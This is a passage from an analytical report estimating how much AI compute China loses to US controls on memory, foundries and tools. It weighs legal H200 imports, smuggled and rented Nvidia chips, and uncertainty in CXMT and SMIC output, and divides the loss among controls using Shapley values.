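The last row uses the Epoch AI model's forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month, at 17 good stacks per wafer. CXMT could reach that level at about the time JCET's plant opens, so packaging might well limit output for a while in 2027 or 2028 if new lines are late.

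The second row affects the estimate for the HBM control. If packagers could handle only 4,500 wafers a month, they would finish about 0.9 million of the 1.3 million 910Cs in that case, and the estimated loss of 0.8 million chips would fall by half. That capacity figure is probably too low, because packagers would have anticipated the demand. SJ Semiconductor's growth since 2022 suggests that they can expand quickly when there is memory to package.

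Larger packages are the other risk. If Huawei relied on extra silicon for most of the fourfold gain it plans between the Ascend 950 and the 970, the 970 would need about 2,700 square millimeters of logic. An interposer holding that logic and eight HBM stacks would be nearly five times the maximum die size, well beyond what SJ Semiconductor now mass-produces. The company finished developing a process for packages six times the maximum die size in the first half of 2026, but has not yet put it into volume production.

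Each extra part in a package adds another chance of failure. The 910C has ten main parts, so a yield of 80% would mean that each one is attached successfully about 97.8% of the time. At that rate, only 72% of packages with 15 parts would work. A wafer would also hold only about 12 of the larger interposers, compared with 39 of those used in the 950DT.

Huawei would get far fewer chips from the same packaging lines, but each would have four times the compute of a 950, so total compute would hardly change. That total would fall only if yields dropped much further, or if Chinese packagers could not make such large packages in volume.

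## How much of the lost output do imports, smuggling and rented chips replace?

China can lose chip output without losing the same amount of compute, because Chinese companies also buy foreign chips legally, obtain smuggled ones and rent chips in foreign data centers. Smuggled and rented chips alone probably make up almost half of their AI compute. The companies would have sought most of this compute even if Huawei had made more chips, so it replaces only part of the loss. A rough guess is that smuggling and renting reduce the 2026 loss caused by the HBM control from about 0.5 million H100e to 0.3 million.

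### A forecast for 2026

In early 2026, Grunewald forecast how much compute China would acquire that year in total from legal imports, domestic production and smuggling. Each B300 counts as about 3.4 H100-equivalents (H100e).

| Source | Median, in B300s | 90% interval, in B300s | Median, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 230,000 | 0 to 300,000 | 0.78 million |
| Domestic production | 40,000 | 25,000 to 200,000 | 0.14 million |
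| Smuggling | 20,000 | 2,000 to 100,000 | 0.07 million |
| Total | 320,000 | 150,000 to 600,000 | 1.1 million |

Grunewald also gave each source's percentage share, and the shares don't match these medians. That need not be a mistake, because medians from a simulation don't add up as averages do. These medians sum to 290,000, not the 320,000 estimated for the total. Domestic production and smuggling have long upper tails, which pull their averages above their medians, while the chance of no legal imports pulls the average for legal imports down. Shares based on averages would therefore give legal imports less than the 72% that the medians imply, and the other two sources more. The upper end of the total's interval is harder to explain, because it equals the sum of the three sources' upper ends, which would happen only if all three ran high together.

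### How many H200s did China get?

Legal imports were supposed to be mostly Nvidia H200s. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million H200s, because it caps sales to China at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. An H200 has the same logic die as an H100 and better memory, as IFP explains elsewhere, so it counts as one H100e. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January.

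Deliveries of H200s fell far short of the cap. In August Nvidia's finance chief said that H200 sales to China had made up less than 1% of the quarter's data-center revenue, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Data-center revenue was $89 billion, so at the reported price of $27,000 a chip, Nvidia sold China fewer than 33,000 that quarter. ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, although Washington had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company.

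Nvidia sold China another $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the next quarter, or about 89,000 chips at the same price, and then stopped shipping them. Its latest forecast includes no data-center revenue from China, Betz reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Nvidia did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

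Revenue therefore implies at most about 120,000 chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China. The estimate may be lower because it was published six days before Nvidia disclosed the $2.4 billion, or because some of the chips stopped in Hong Kong. Either way, legal imports supplied roughly 0.04 to 0.12 million H100e, compared with a forecast of 0.78 million.

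Beijing is partly responsible for the shortfall. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that China withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips would cost about $16 billion, five times what Nvidia has reported selling, so Nvidia can't have booked most of them as sales. If Beijing let them in, China would gain 0.6 million H100e, more than the best guess for what it lost to the HBM control in 2026. Compute that Beijing turns away doesn't belong in the estimate of forgone compute, because American controls didn't cause that loss.

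### Why do the smuggling estimates differ so much?

*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the power the chips need, so this figure has to be converted before it can be compared with Grunewald's 20,000 B300s.

An alleged smuggling case involving servers from the American company Supermicro allows a rough conversion from power to H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the $2.5 billion of servers in that case as about 141,000 H100e, and Grunewald writes that they would need over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power at most 2.1 million H100e. If all the chips were older H100s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, it would power about 1.1 million.

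Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the same claim into up to 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. A recent Nvidia chip uses about that much by itself, so this estimate leaves no power for the rest of the server or for cooling. A million chips or fewer would be more realistic.

The SemiAnalysis claim is therefore 16 to 31 times Grunewald's median. Part of the gap exists because Grunewald's figure covers only 2026, while SemiAnalysis's has no stated start date and is probably a running total. The next table gives the main estimates in the same unit. Its last two rows are calculations from figures that Nanos and colleagues published.

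| Estimate | Period | H100e smuggled | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 0.10 million | 0.01 to 0.60 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 0.16 million | 0.06 to 0.42 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 0.31 million | 0.18 to 0.57 million |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 0.48 million | 0.19 to 1.3 million |
| Grunewald | 2026 | 0.07 million | 0.01 to 0.34 million |
| From trade statistics | 2026 | 0.3 to 0.6 million | None |
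| From 1.5 gigawatts | Not stated | 1.1 to 2.1 million | None |

The first row is Epoch AI's conversion of an estimate from Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Epoch AI borrowed part of their method for its own estimate, so the two estimates are not independent.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute at the time. The estimate averages two approaches. One adds up publicly alleged cases, about 282,000 H100e, discounts that total because some allegations are doubtful, and then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each one sells. The first approach depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%, and this range explains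 most of the uncertainty.

The list of cases is uncertain too. Almost two-fifths of the 282,000 H100e comes from about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without the 50,000 chips, the alleged total falls to about 170,000 H100e. But Grunewald also cites a report that a series of deals moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, though some of these may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

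### What do the trade statistics add?

The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, according to Nanos and colleagues. This gap doesn't by itself show how much was smuggled. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia is counted as trade between the two only in China's figures, whether or not the sale was legal. The category also includes unrestricted servers.

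Prices are better evidence. Chinese imports from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. That price fits a server with eight chips, although the article treats it as the price of one chip. Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs $40,000, so eight would cost $320,000 before the rest of the server.

Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100e. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if the customs values include that markup, the same money would buy only 310,000 to 410,000. The total may also include licensed H200 servers, which would lower the figure further. Chips that arrived by other routes would raise it.

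*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an older comparison by Juniewicz, supports the same conclusion with a smaller figure. It found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, a bit more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for the same two years.

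Adding 0.3 to 0.6 million for 2026 to Epoch AI's 0.66 million through 2025 gives 1.0 to 1.3 million H100e. That is near the bottom of the range implied by 1.5 gigawatts, so the SemiAnalysis claim is plausible as a cumulative total, although it relies on private data that outsiders can't check. China would have had room for the chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centers there.

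Grunewald's median estimate of smuggling in 2026 now looks several times too low. He may have expected legal H200s to take business from smugglers, which would have been reasonable in January. His forecast of the total has held up better. Domestic production of perhaps 1.1 million H100e, legal imports of 0.1 million and smuggled chips of 0.3 to 0.6 million add up to 1.5 to 1.8 million, which is within his 90% interval. But Chinese designers supplied most of that total, where he had expected legal imports to.

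### How much do Chinese firms rent, and what will the new rule remove?

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Before November, the Institute for Progress projected that they would have access to about 1 million H100e this way at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later, according to Kok and colleagues. They also quote an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, who estimates that overseas data centers provide about 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute. If the 1 million H100e is 30% of the total, Chinese firms would have about 3.3 million in all, reasonably close to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million.

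Cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so these numbers are all outside estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that the amount could be from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the most that could be available to Chinese customers, so a value near 1 million seems much more likely.

The November 2026 rule directly restricts China's access to rented chips. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company headquartered there. The threshold is 12 million on the regulatory performance scale, equivalent to about 760 H100s, or less than a thousandth of what Chinese firms are thought to rent. Linked data centers count as one. Exporters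 also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

Data centers that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The terms may still change, because the public can comment on the rule until 19 January. The law firm considers some of the government's claims about earlier rentals contestable.

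The rule can have little effect in 2026 but could have a large one in 2027. If existing rentals continue and nothing new opens, Chinese firms will have 1.8 million fewer H100e at the end of 2027 than the Institute for Progress projected. If existing rentals end too, they will have up to 2.8 million fewer. Licenses would reduce either loss, as would data centers inside the United States, where Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can still legally build and use capacity from abroad.

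Kok and colleagues report that Tencent told investors reduced access could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model, and that Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data-center plans. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant for ByteDance. Chinese factories can't make up the difference soon. A Maybank analyst told the same reporters that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips.

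### From gross loss to net loss

The output China loses to a control is a gross loss. The net loss allows for the foreign compute that Chinese firms obtained to make up for it:

net loss = lost domestic output − extra foreign compute obtained because of that loss

Foreign compute replaces lost Chinese output only if firms bought or rented it because Chinese chips were scarce. A firm that smuggles in Nvidia chips because it prefers them to Ascends would probably have done so even if Huawei had unlimited memory. Subtracting all foreign compute from the lost output would therefore overstate replacement, but nobody appears to have estimated what share to subtract.

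Legal imports probably replaced very little of the lost output in 2026. Chinese firms ordered at least sixteen times as many H200s as they received, so the US and Chinese governments set the quantity, and a worse shortage of Huawei's Ascend chips would not have raised it much. Beijing might have approved more imported chips if Huawei had made fewer of its own, but it held back 600,000 even while Huawei could not meet demand.

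Smuggling responds more readily to shortages. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, and smugglers reportedly moved over $1 billion of chips into China by July. Epoch AI notes that gray-market demand seemed to fall once the United States lifted the restriction. Renting was probably the easiest replacement, since it was generally legal and Chinese firms were hurrying to secure more capacity abroad before the November rule.

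If a quarter of the chips smuggled in 2026 and a tenth of the compute rented at the end of that year served demand that Huawei would otherwise have met, they would replace about 0.2 million H100e of lost output. This would reduce the HBM control's loss from 0.5 million to 0.3 million H100e. Both shares are guesses. If both were zero, the net loss would equal the gross loss, and if both were two and a half times as large, there would be no net loss.

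From 2027, the compute China loses after counting imports, smuggling and rented chips should move closer to the compute it loses in domestic output. If the remote-access rule works, a chip that Huawei fails to make will be harder to replace, so the controls on memory, foundries and tools will reduce China's available compute by more, even if they don't reduce chip production any further.

### What if Nvidia could sell freely?

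A world with no controls at all is the hardest case to estimate, because China might then have more compute and a smaller chip industry. Chinese demand is strong even for Nvidia's weak chips. Epoch AI counts almost $18 billion of H20 imports before the April 2025 restriction, which provided only about 220,000 H100e of compute. Buyers therefore paid around $82,000 per H100e, three times the H200's price for the same calculation speed, though this comparison exaggerates how much they overpaid because they also valued the H20's fast memory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 China would have 2.69 million chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, compared with 1.9 million Ascends.

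If Chinese firms could buy a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would get 2.3 million H100e, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei. But Nvidia would have to take those chips from other customers. The Institute for Progress found that demand for all the main inputs far exceeded supply, and estimated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s.

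Huawei would probably sell fewer chips if US chips were sold openly in China, but it would still sell some because Beijing wants state bodies to buy Chinese products. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips. If he is right, open sales would have slowed that move. Huawei would have earned less from its Ascend chips over the years, and SMIC and CXMT would have had less reason to expand for AI.

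This changes how much compute China loses to a control on a single stage. In an invented example, Chinese buyers have enough money and electricity for 3 million H100e a year. Huawei can make 1 million under the HBM control and 1.5 million without it, and Nvidia can supply the rest whenever the government allows.

| | Compute with the HBM control | Compute without it | Loss from the HBM control |
|---|---|---|---|
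| Finished-chip controls in place | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 0.5 million |
| No finished-chip controls | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | None |

If Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia chips, China loses the compute of every Ascend that Huawei can't make. If they can, they replace the missing Ascends with Nvidia chips, and the HBM control reduces Huawei's sales but not China's compute. The loss would fall between the two rows if Nvidia could supply only part of what Chinese buyers wanted. If it could supply just 1 million H100e, for instance, buyers would still want every Ascend, and the loss would again be 0.5 million.

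The losses calculated in the earlier chapters assume the first row, with finished-chip controls as they stood in 2026 and few legal imports. They are gross losses, so they don't subtract the compute China gets from smuggled or rented chips. They are suitable for estimating how much compute China loses to one more control while the others remain. But if Washington and Beijing both allowed large Nvidia sales, the same controls on memory, foundries and tools would reduce China's compute by much less.

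## How should the loss be divided among the stages, and how wide is the uncertainty?

The separate losses from the memory, foundry and tool controls don't add up to the total loss. Lifting both the HBM control and the TSMC ban would give China more compute than the sum of the gains from lifting each alone. Lifting both the TSMC ban and the tool controls would give it less than the sum, because both keep Huawei's dies small and lifting either would largely fix that. Dividing the total among the controls therefore requires a rule, and the choice of rule can change a control's share by a factor of two or more.

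The size of the loss is just as uncertain. For the HBM control in 2026, the loss could be anywhere from near zero to about 1.1 million H100e, mainly because nobody knows how much foreign memory China could have bought.

### Why the order matters

In an invented example, a country under a foundry ban and an HBM ban can get logic dies for 2 million AI chips a year and HBM for 1 million. Without the foundry ban it would have dies for 5 million chips, and without the HBM ban it would have memory for 4 million. The scarcer part limits output, so the country makes 1 million chips a year now and would make 4 million with neither ban. Together, the bans reduce its output by 3 million chips a year.

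| Ban lifted first | Chips gained from lifting the foundry ban | Chips gained from lifting the HBM ban |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | None | 3 million |
| HBM | 2 million | 1 million |
| Average of the two orders | 1 million | 2 million |

If the foundry ban is lifted first, output stays at 1 million chips because there is no memory for the extra dies. Lifting the HBM ban then raises output to 4 million, so the HBM ban seems to have caused the whole loss. If the HBM ban is lifted first, output rises only to 2 million because the dies run out. Lifting the foundry ban then raises it to 4 million, so the foundry ban seems to have caused most of the loss.

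The effects of the two bans, measured separately, don't add up to the total loss of 3 million chips. Lifting only the foundry ban adds no chips and lifting only the HBM ban adds 1 million, which leaves two-thirds of the loss unaccounted for. If each ban were instead the only one in force, the foundry ban would reduce output by 2 million chips and the HBM ban by 3 million, which together exceed the total loss.

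### Averaging over the orders

The last row of the table shows the usual compromise, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. Each control's share is the output its removal adds, averaged over every order in which the controls could be lifted. The shares always add up to the total, and a control whose removal doesn't change output in any order gets no share.

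The same method works on rough figures for China in 2026. Suppose that without the HBM control Huawei would have imported memory with the capacity of 13 million of the older stacks and put it into Ascend 950DTs. Suppose also that without the TSMC ban all its 950s would have had dies as large as the 910C's. Ending the HBM control alone would then add about 0.5 million H100e, and ending the TSMC ban alone about 0.35 million. Ending both would add 1.4 million, more than the sum of the separate gains, because the larger dies would also speed up all the extra chips.

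| Control lifted first | H100e gained from lifting the HBM control | H100e gained from lifting the TSMC ban |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 0.5 million | 0.9 million |
| TSMC | 1.05 million | 0.35 million |
| Average | 0.8 million | 0.6 million |

These figures assume that Huawei would have made all its 950PRs anyway. The average attributes somewhat more of the loss to memory, but either control can have the larger share, depending on the order in which the two are counted.

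An average over the orders in which controls could be lifted isn't always the right answer, because some orders are more likely than others. In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked for relief on HBM and not for more access to TSMC. The relevant estimate of China's gain from that concession alone is 0.5 million, since the other controls would stay in place.

### Why tool controls are harder to credit

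Including the tool controls makes the averages less stable. If better tools would have let SMIC make large dies as well as TSMC does, lifting the tool controls would also add 0.35 million H100e, and lifting the TSMC ban afterwards would add nothing. With three controls to average over, the HBM control's share rises from 0.8 million to about 0.9 million, and the other two get just under 0.3 million each. The HBM control's share rises, even though nothing about memory has changed, because there are now two ways to get large dies. Huawei therefore already has large dies when the HBM control is lifted in more of the possible orders of lifting the controls, and extra memory is worth more at that point.

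The Shapley value divides a loss among controls, not stages, and tool controls affect both logic and memory. Suppose the invented country also faces a tool ban, and lifting it would let domestic factories supply enough dies and HBM for 1 million more chips. Lifting the ban then adds exactly 1 million chips whatever order the controls are lifted in, so the ban's share of the loss is easy to calculate. It is harder to assign that million to a stage, because the extra chips need both the dies and the HBM.

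If the tool ban is lifted first, the extra HBM produces the extra chips and the extra dies go unused. If it is lifted after the HBM ban but before the foundry ban, memory is already plentiful, so the extra dies produce the extra chips. Memory accounts for the million in five of the six possible orders of lifting the three bans, and logic in one, so an analyst could assign 83% of it to memory and 17% to logic. Doing the same for China would require separate estimates of how much SMIC and CXMT would have gained from better tools, and nobody appears to have published either.

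### Dividing the gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI divides a different quantity, the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM alone. It splits this gap into how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute each gets per gigabyte. The gap is about 200-fold in 2026, much larger than the 25-fold gap in total output, because it excludes the 950PR and every Huawei chip with foreign memory.

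| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM, Nvidia ÷ Huawei | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte, Nvidia ÷ Huawei | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute, Nvidia ÷ Huawei | About 200 | About 100 |
| Share of the compute gap due to memory supply | 81% | 52% |

The last row is a calculation from Epoch AI's numbers. The two factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and memory's share in 2026 is:

log 73 ÷ (log 73 + log 2.7) = 81%

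On this scale, memory supply explains about four-fifths of the gap in 2026 and only about half in 2028.

Logarithms give the same split in either order, but they divide a ratio instead of a number of chips. Suppose Huawei makes 1 million H100e in 2028 and closes both gaps. If it gets 11 times as much memory first, output rises by 10 million, and the ninefold gain in compute per gigabyte then adds 88 million. In the opposite order, compute per gigabyte adds 8 million and memory adds 90 million. As in the invented example, whichever improvement comes last accounts for most of the increase.

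The 11-fold gap in usable HBM also has more than one cause. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which Epoch models as a tenth of CXMT's output. That gives Huawei about 9% of the world's HBM wafers, compared with 44% for Nvidia, or about a fivefold difference. The remaining factor of slightly more than two comes mostly from CXMT's lower yields and the delay before new capacity produces finished chips. Better tools might have narrowed this part of the gap.

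### Why the gap isn't a loss

These percentages do not measure the effect of the controls. Even if Washington lifted every restriction, nobody expects Huawei would match Nvidia, which would still have far more customers, most of them outside China.

Nvidia's design choices can also change the gap. Nvidia reportedly planned to give its Rubin Ultra chip 1 terabyte of memory, but because of the shortage it is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI uses 256 gigabytes as its median. Less memory per chip means more compute per gigabyte, which partly explains the factor of 9 in 2028. If Nvidia kept the full terabyte and made only that chip, the factor would fall to a little over 2. The total gap would shrink from about 100-fold to 25-fold, and memory's share of it would rise from half to about three-quarters, even if the controls and Huawei's output stayed the same.

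### When does memory stop being the main problem?

Epoch AI's breakdown is more useful as a guide to what will limit Huawei next. CXMT's growing output has some of the same effect as lifting the HBM control, because each additional stack makes the quality of the logic chips packaged with it matter more. The amount of compute China loses to the TSMC ban and the tool controls should therefore rise as its memory supply improves.

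Even so, SMIC could have enough wafers in 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e that year with Chinese HBM. That would take roughly as much silicon as 2 million Ascend 950s, or 5 million dies of 400 square millimeters after allowing for packaging failures. At the two higher defect densities in the yield table for tool controls, SMIC could make those dies with 5,000 to 8,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expect it to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027.

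Wafers would become scarce if Huawei tried to match Nvidia's compute per gigabyte by adding silicon. It would need nine times as many dies, or about 45,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, which would leave little for phones or for other AI chip designers. Epoch AI also models an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply and its output reaches 11 million H100e in 2028. The dies for that output would take 55,000 to 90,000 wafers a month. SMIC couldn't make the number at the upper end of that range, so Huawei might fall short of 11 million H100e even with that much smuggled memory.

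The shift is smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth. In 2026 Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's, so the memory shortage explains all of the 71-fold gap in total bandwidth. In 2028 the gap is 32-fold, and memory supply still explains about 70% of it. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that doesn't follow the slower industry standard, which could narrow the gap further.

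Huawei may also get less of CXMT's memory than Epoch AI assumes. Alibaba is a major CXMT customer and owns almost 4% of the company. The Information reports that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are testing CXMT's HBM3E. Any stacks they get would lower Huawei's output but not necessarily China's.

### Which uncertainties matter most in 2026?

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the 2026 loss from the HBM control. The third column assumes China could have bought 13 million stacks, which gives a loss of about 0.7 million H100e if Huawei would have made the 950PRs anyway. The last column assumes unlimited memory, so SMIC's dies set the limit. It starts from the worked case with 7 million Chinese stacks, where the loss is about 2.2 million.

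| Uncertain input | Range tested | H100e lost, with limited imports | H100e lost, with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign memory China could have bought | 8 to 20 million stacks | 0.3 to 1.2 million | Does not apply |
| 950PRs that exist only because of the control | All to none | 0.3 to 0.7 million | 1.8 to 2.2 million |
| Foreign memory left over from 2025 | 4.3 million stacks to none | 0.7 to 1.0 million | 1.8 to 2.2 million |
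| Smuggled HBM | Twice Epoch AI's estimate to none | 0.5 to 0.8 million | 1.8 to 2.2 million |
| Real speed of a 910C | 0.6 to 0.8 H100e | 0.5 to 0.7 million | 1.6 to 2.2 million |
| CXMT's HBM output | 18.6 to 2.5 million stacks | No change | 1.3 to 2.5 million |
| SMIC's yield on 910C dies | 35% to 65% | No change | 1.6 to 3.4 million |
| Timing of CXMT's ramp | As forecast, or a quarter as much | No change | 2.2 to 2.5 million |

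With limited imports, the largest source of uncertainty is how much memory China could have bought. If the five inputs that affect that column are independent, the width of their combined range is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared widths. That gives about 1.1 million H100e, only a fifth wider than the range in the first row alone. The best guess is half a million, with a range from near zero to about 1.1 million. Better evidence about how much HBM Samsung would have sold to China in 2026 would narrow this range a lot, but better data on SMIC or CXMT would hardly help.

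If memory were unlimited, SMIC's yield would have the largest effect, but the upper half of the range looks doubtful. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites mid-2025 reports that SMIC's yields were below 50%, against 90% at TSMC for the same class of process. SMIC's yields may have improved since. At a 50% yield, the loss would be about 2.5 million H100e.

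### How uncertain is CXMT's output?

The range for CXMT comes from Grunewald's 80% interval of 2.5 to 18.6 million stacks for 2026. The top of that interval now looks unachievable. At 17 good stacks per wafer, CXMT would have to put about 91,000 wafers a month into HBM all year, and Wang and colleagues expect it to reach only 30,000 by the end of 2026. Even the bottom may be too high, since the wafers CXMT started in time would yield only about 1.5 to 1.9 million stacks.

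News about CXMT also supports the low end. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a ZDNet Korea report that the company's HBM3 was still in testing, that it had ordered supplies only for sample runs, and that mass production in 2026 was unlikely. According to The Information, CXMT plans to expand its HBM3E production in 2027. Reuters reports that CXMT has sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, one modified to improve yields, which suggests that the design was still changing in October.

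Forecasts of actual production depend heavily on timing. Without Epoch AI's two timing assumptions (the year-end rates and the five-month lag), its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would rise to about 960,000, and Huawei's forecast output for 2026 would rise from 0.88 million H100e to about 1.2 million. Both assumptions seem right, given how late CXMT's ramp has been.

CXMT's stacks largely cancel out when the loss is measured against a fixed amount of imports, so the estimate could be right even if its assumptions about CXMT's output and timing were badly wrong.

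Smuggling changes the loss, since Huawei would have had no reason to smuggle HBM it could buy legally. The table covers up to twice the amount of smuggled HBM in Epoch AI's model for 2025 and 2026 together. The low end of that range seems at least as likely as the high end, given how much the price of smuggled memory has risen since Epoch AI made its assumption.

### Does the unit change the answer?

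The choice of unit changes the 2026 gap with Nvidia by a factor of three, but it changes the loss from the HBM control much less. In the case with 13 million imported stacks, Huawei forgoes 43% of the compute and 39% of the bandwidth it would otherwise have produced.

The share of the loss assigned to the TSMC ban depends heavily on the unit. Without the ban, larger dies would have added about 0.35 million H100e in 2026 but almost no bandwidth, so an analyst who measures the loss in bandwidth would assign nearly all of it to memory. That would be reasonable for a company that mostly wants to serve chatbots, but not for one that wants to train models.

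H100e can greatly understate a chip's usefulness for serving trained models. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100e, although each H20 is arguably better than an H100 at this task.

Estimates of how many Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip also vary. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that one Nvidia Blackwell chip equals about three 910Cs, or 4.5 to 5.1 chips from the newer 950 series. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, put the ratio at four to one. Epoch AI's comparison of the 950 with the B300, using 4-bit numbers, gives 6.75. The ratio depends on which Blackwell chip and number format the analyst picks, so estimates in "Blackwell equivalents" can differ by half even when everyone agrees on the number of Ascend chips.

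### How much does software take away?

All these figures use the speeds on the specification sheet. According to Blablová and Rahman, DeepSeek found that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, although the specifications imply nearly 80%. They infer that the 910C runs at about 593 trillion operations a second, or 80% of its own theoretical maximum.

But the H100 doesn't reach its maximum speed either, and they also cite SemiAnalysis tests in which it reached 70% to 75%. If DeepSeek compared the 910C's real speed with the H100's theoretical speed, the two chips fall short by about the same proportion, and 0.8 H100e is still a fair value for a 910C. If it compared the real speeds of both chips, a 910C is worth only 0.6 H100e. That would reduce the loss caused by the HBM control from 0.7 million to 0.5 million H100e, because the chips Huawei failed to make would also have been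 less useful.

Tests on a single chip probably understate the problem for large training runs. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia because it couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. More Ascends might have helped very little with that job at that time.

Software also makes a large difference on Nvidia's own hardware. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (word fragments) per second per chip, depending only on the program that ran the model. Huawei's software could improve quickly if Chinese labs have to use Ascends and help fix the bugs. Then the same number of missing chips would mean a larger loss of useful compute in 2028 than in 2026.

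### Are the estimates independent?

Most of these estimates aren't independent, because they start from the work of one firm, SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues published the figures of 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks, 2.9 million TSMC dies and 60,000 SMIC wafers a month. Grunewald also uses the SMIC figure. Wang and colleagues, who also write for SemiAnalysis, published the forecasts of CXMT's HBM wafers and yields. Two of them also co-wrote the Patel article.

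Epoch AI's model uses those CXMT wafer forecasts and starts from a stockpile of about 13 million HBM stacks. It bases Nvidia's share of the world's HBM on SemiAnalysis's estimates of world capacity, so both sides of its comparison between Huawei and Nvidia depend on SemiAnalysis. ChinaTalk's count of China's chips uses data from Epoch AI.

Press reports can make agreement look wider than it is. For example, Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* predicts over a million Chinese-made accelerators from Huawei and Cambricon in 2026, but it takes its figures from J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis.

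Averaging estimates reduces only the errors they don't share. If three independent estimates could each be off by 50%, their average would typically be off by about 29%, but an error in a wafer count used by all three would carry through to the average in full. The loss estimates for 2026 also have this weakness, because they rely on SemiAnalysis's figures for the stockpile and for CXMT's yields.

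Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* describes a Citrini Research model that puts CXMT's capacity at about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, the same as Wang and colleagues' figure. Citrini probably didn't just copy their numbers, because the two sources differ slightly on Micron's capacity. But Citrini's figure covers all of CXMT's memory, and the loss depends on the small part that becomes HBM.

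Yields are a better check. In June, Wang and colleagues modeled a 25% yield for CXMT's HBM3, which is within the 20% to 30% that Reuters reported for the company's HBM3E in October. HBM3E is a different generation of memory, and Wang and colleagues expected at least its taller stacks to yield less than HBM3. The match still makes it unlikely that their yield figure is badly wrong.

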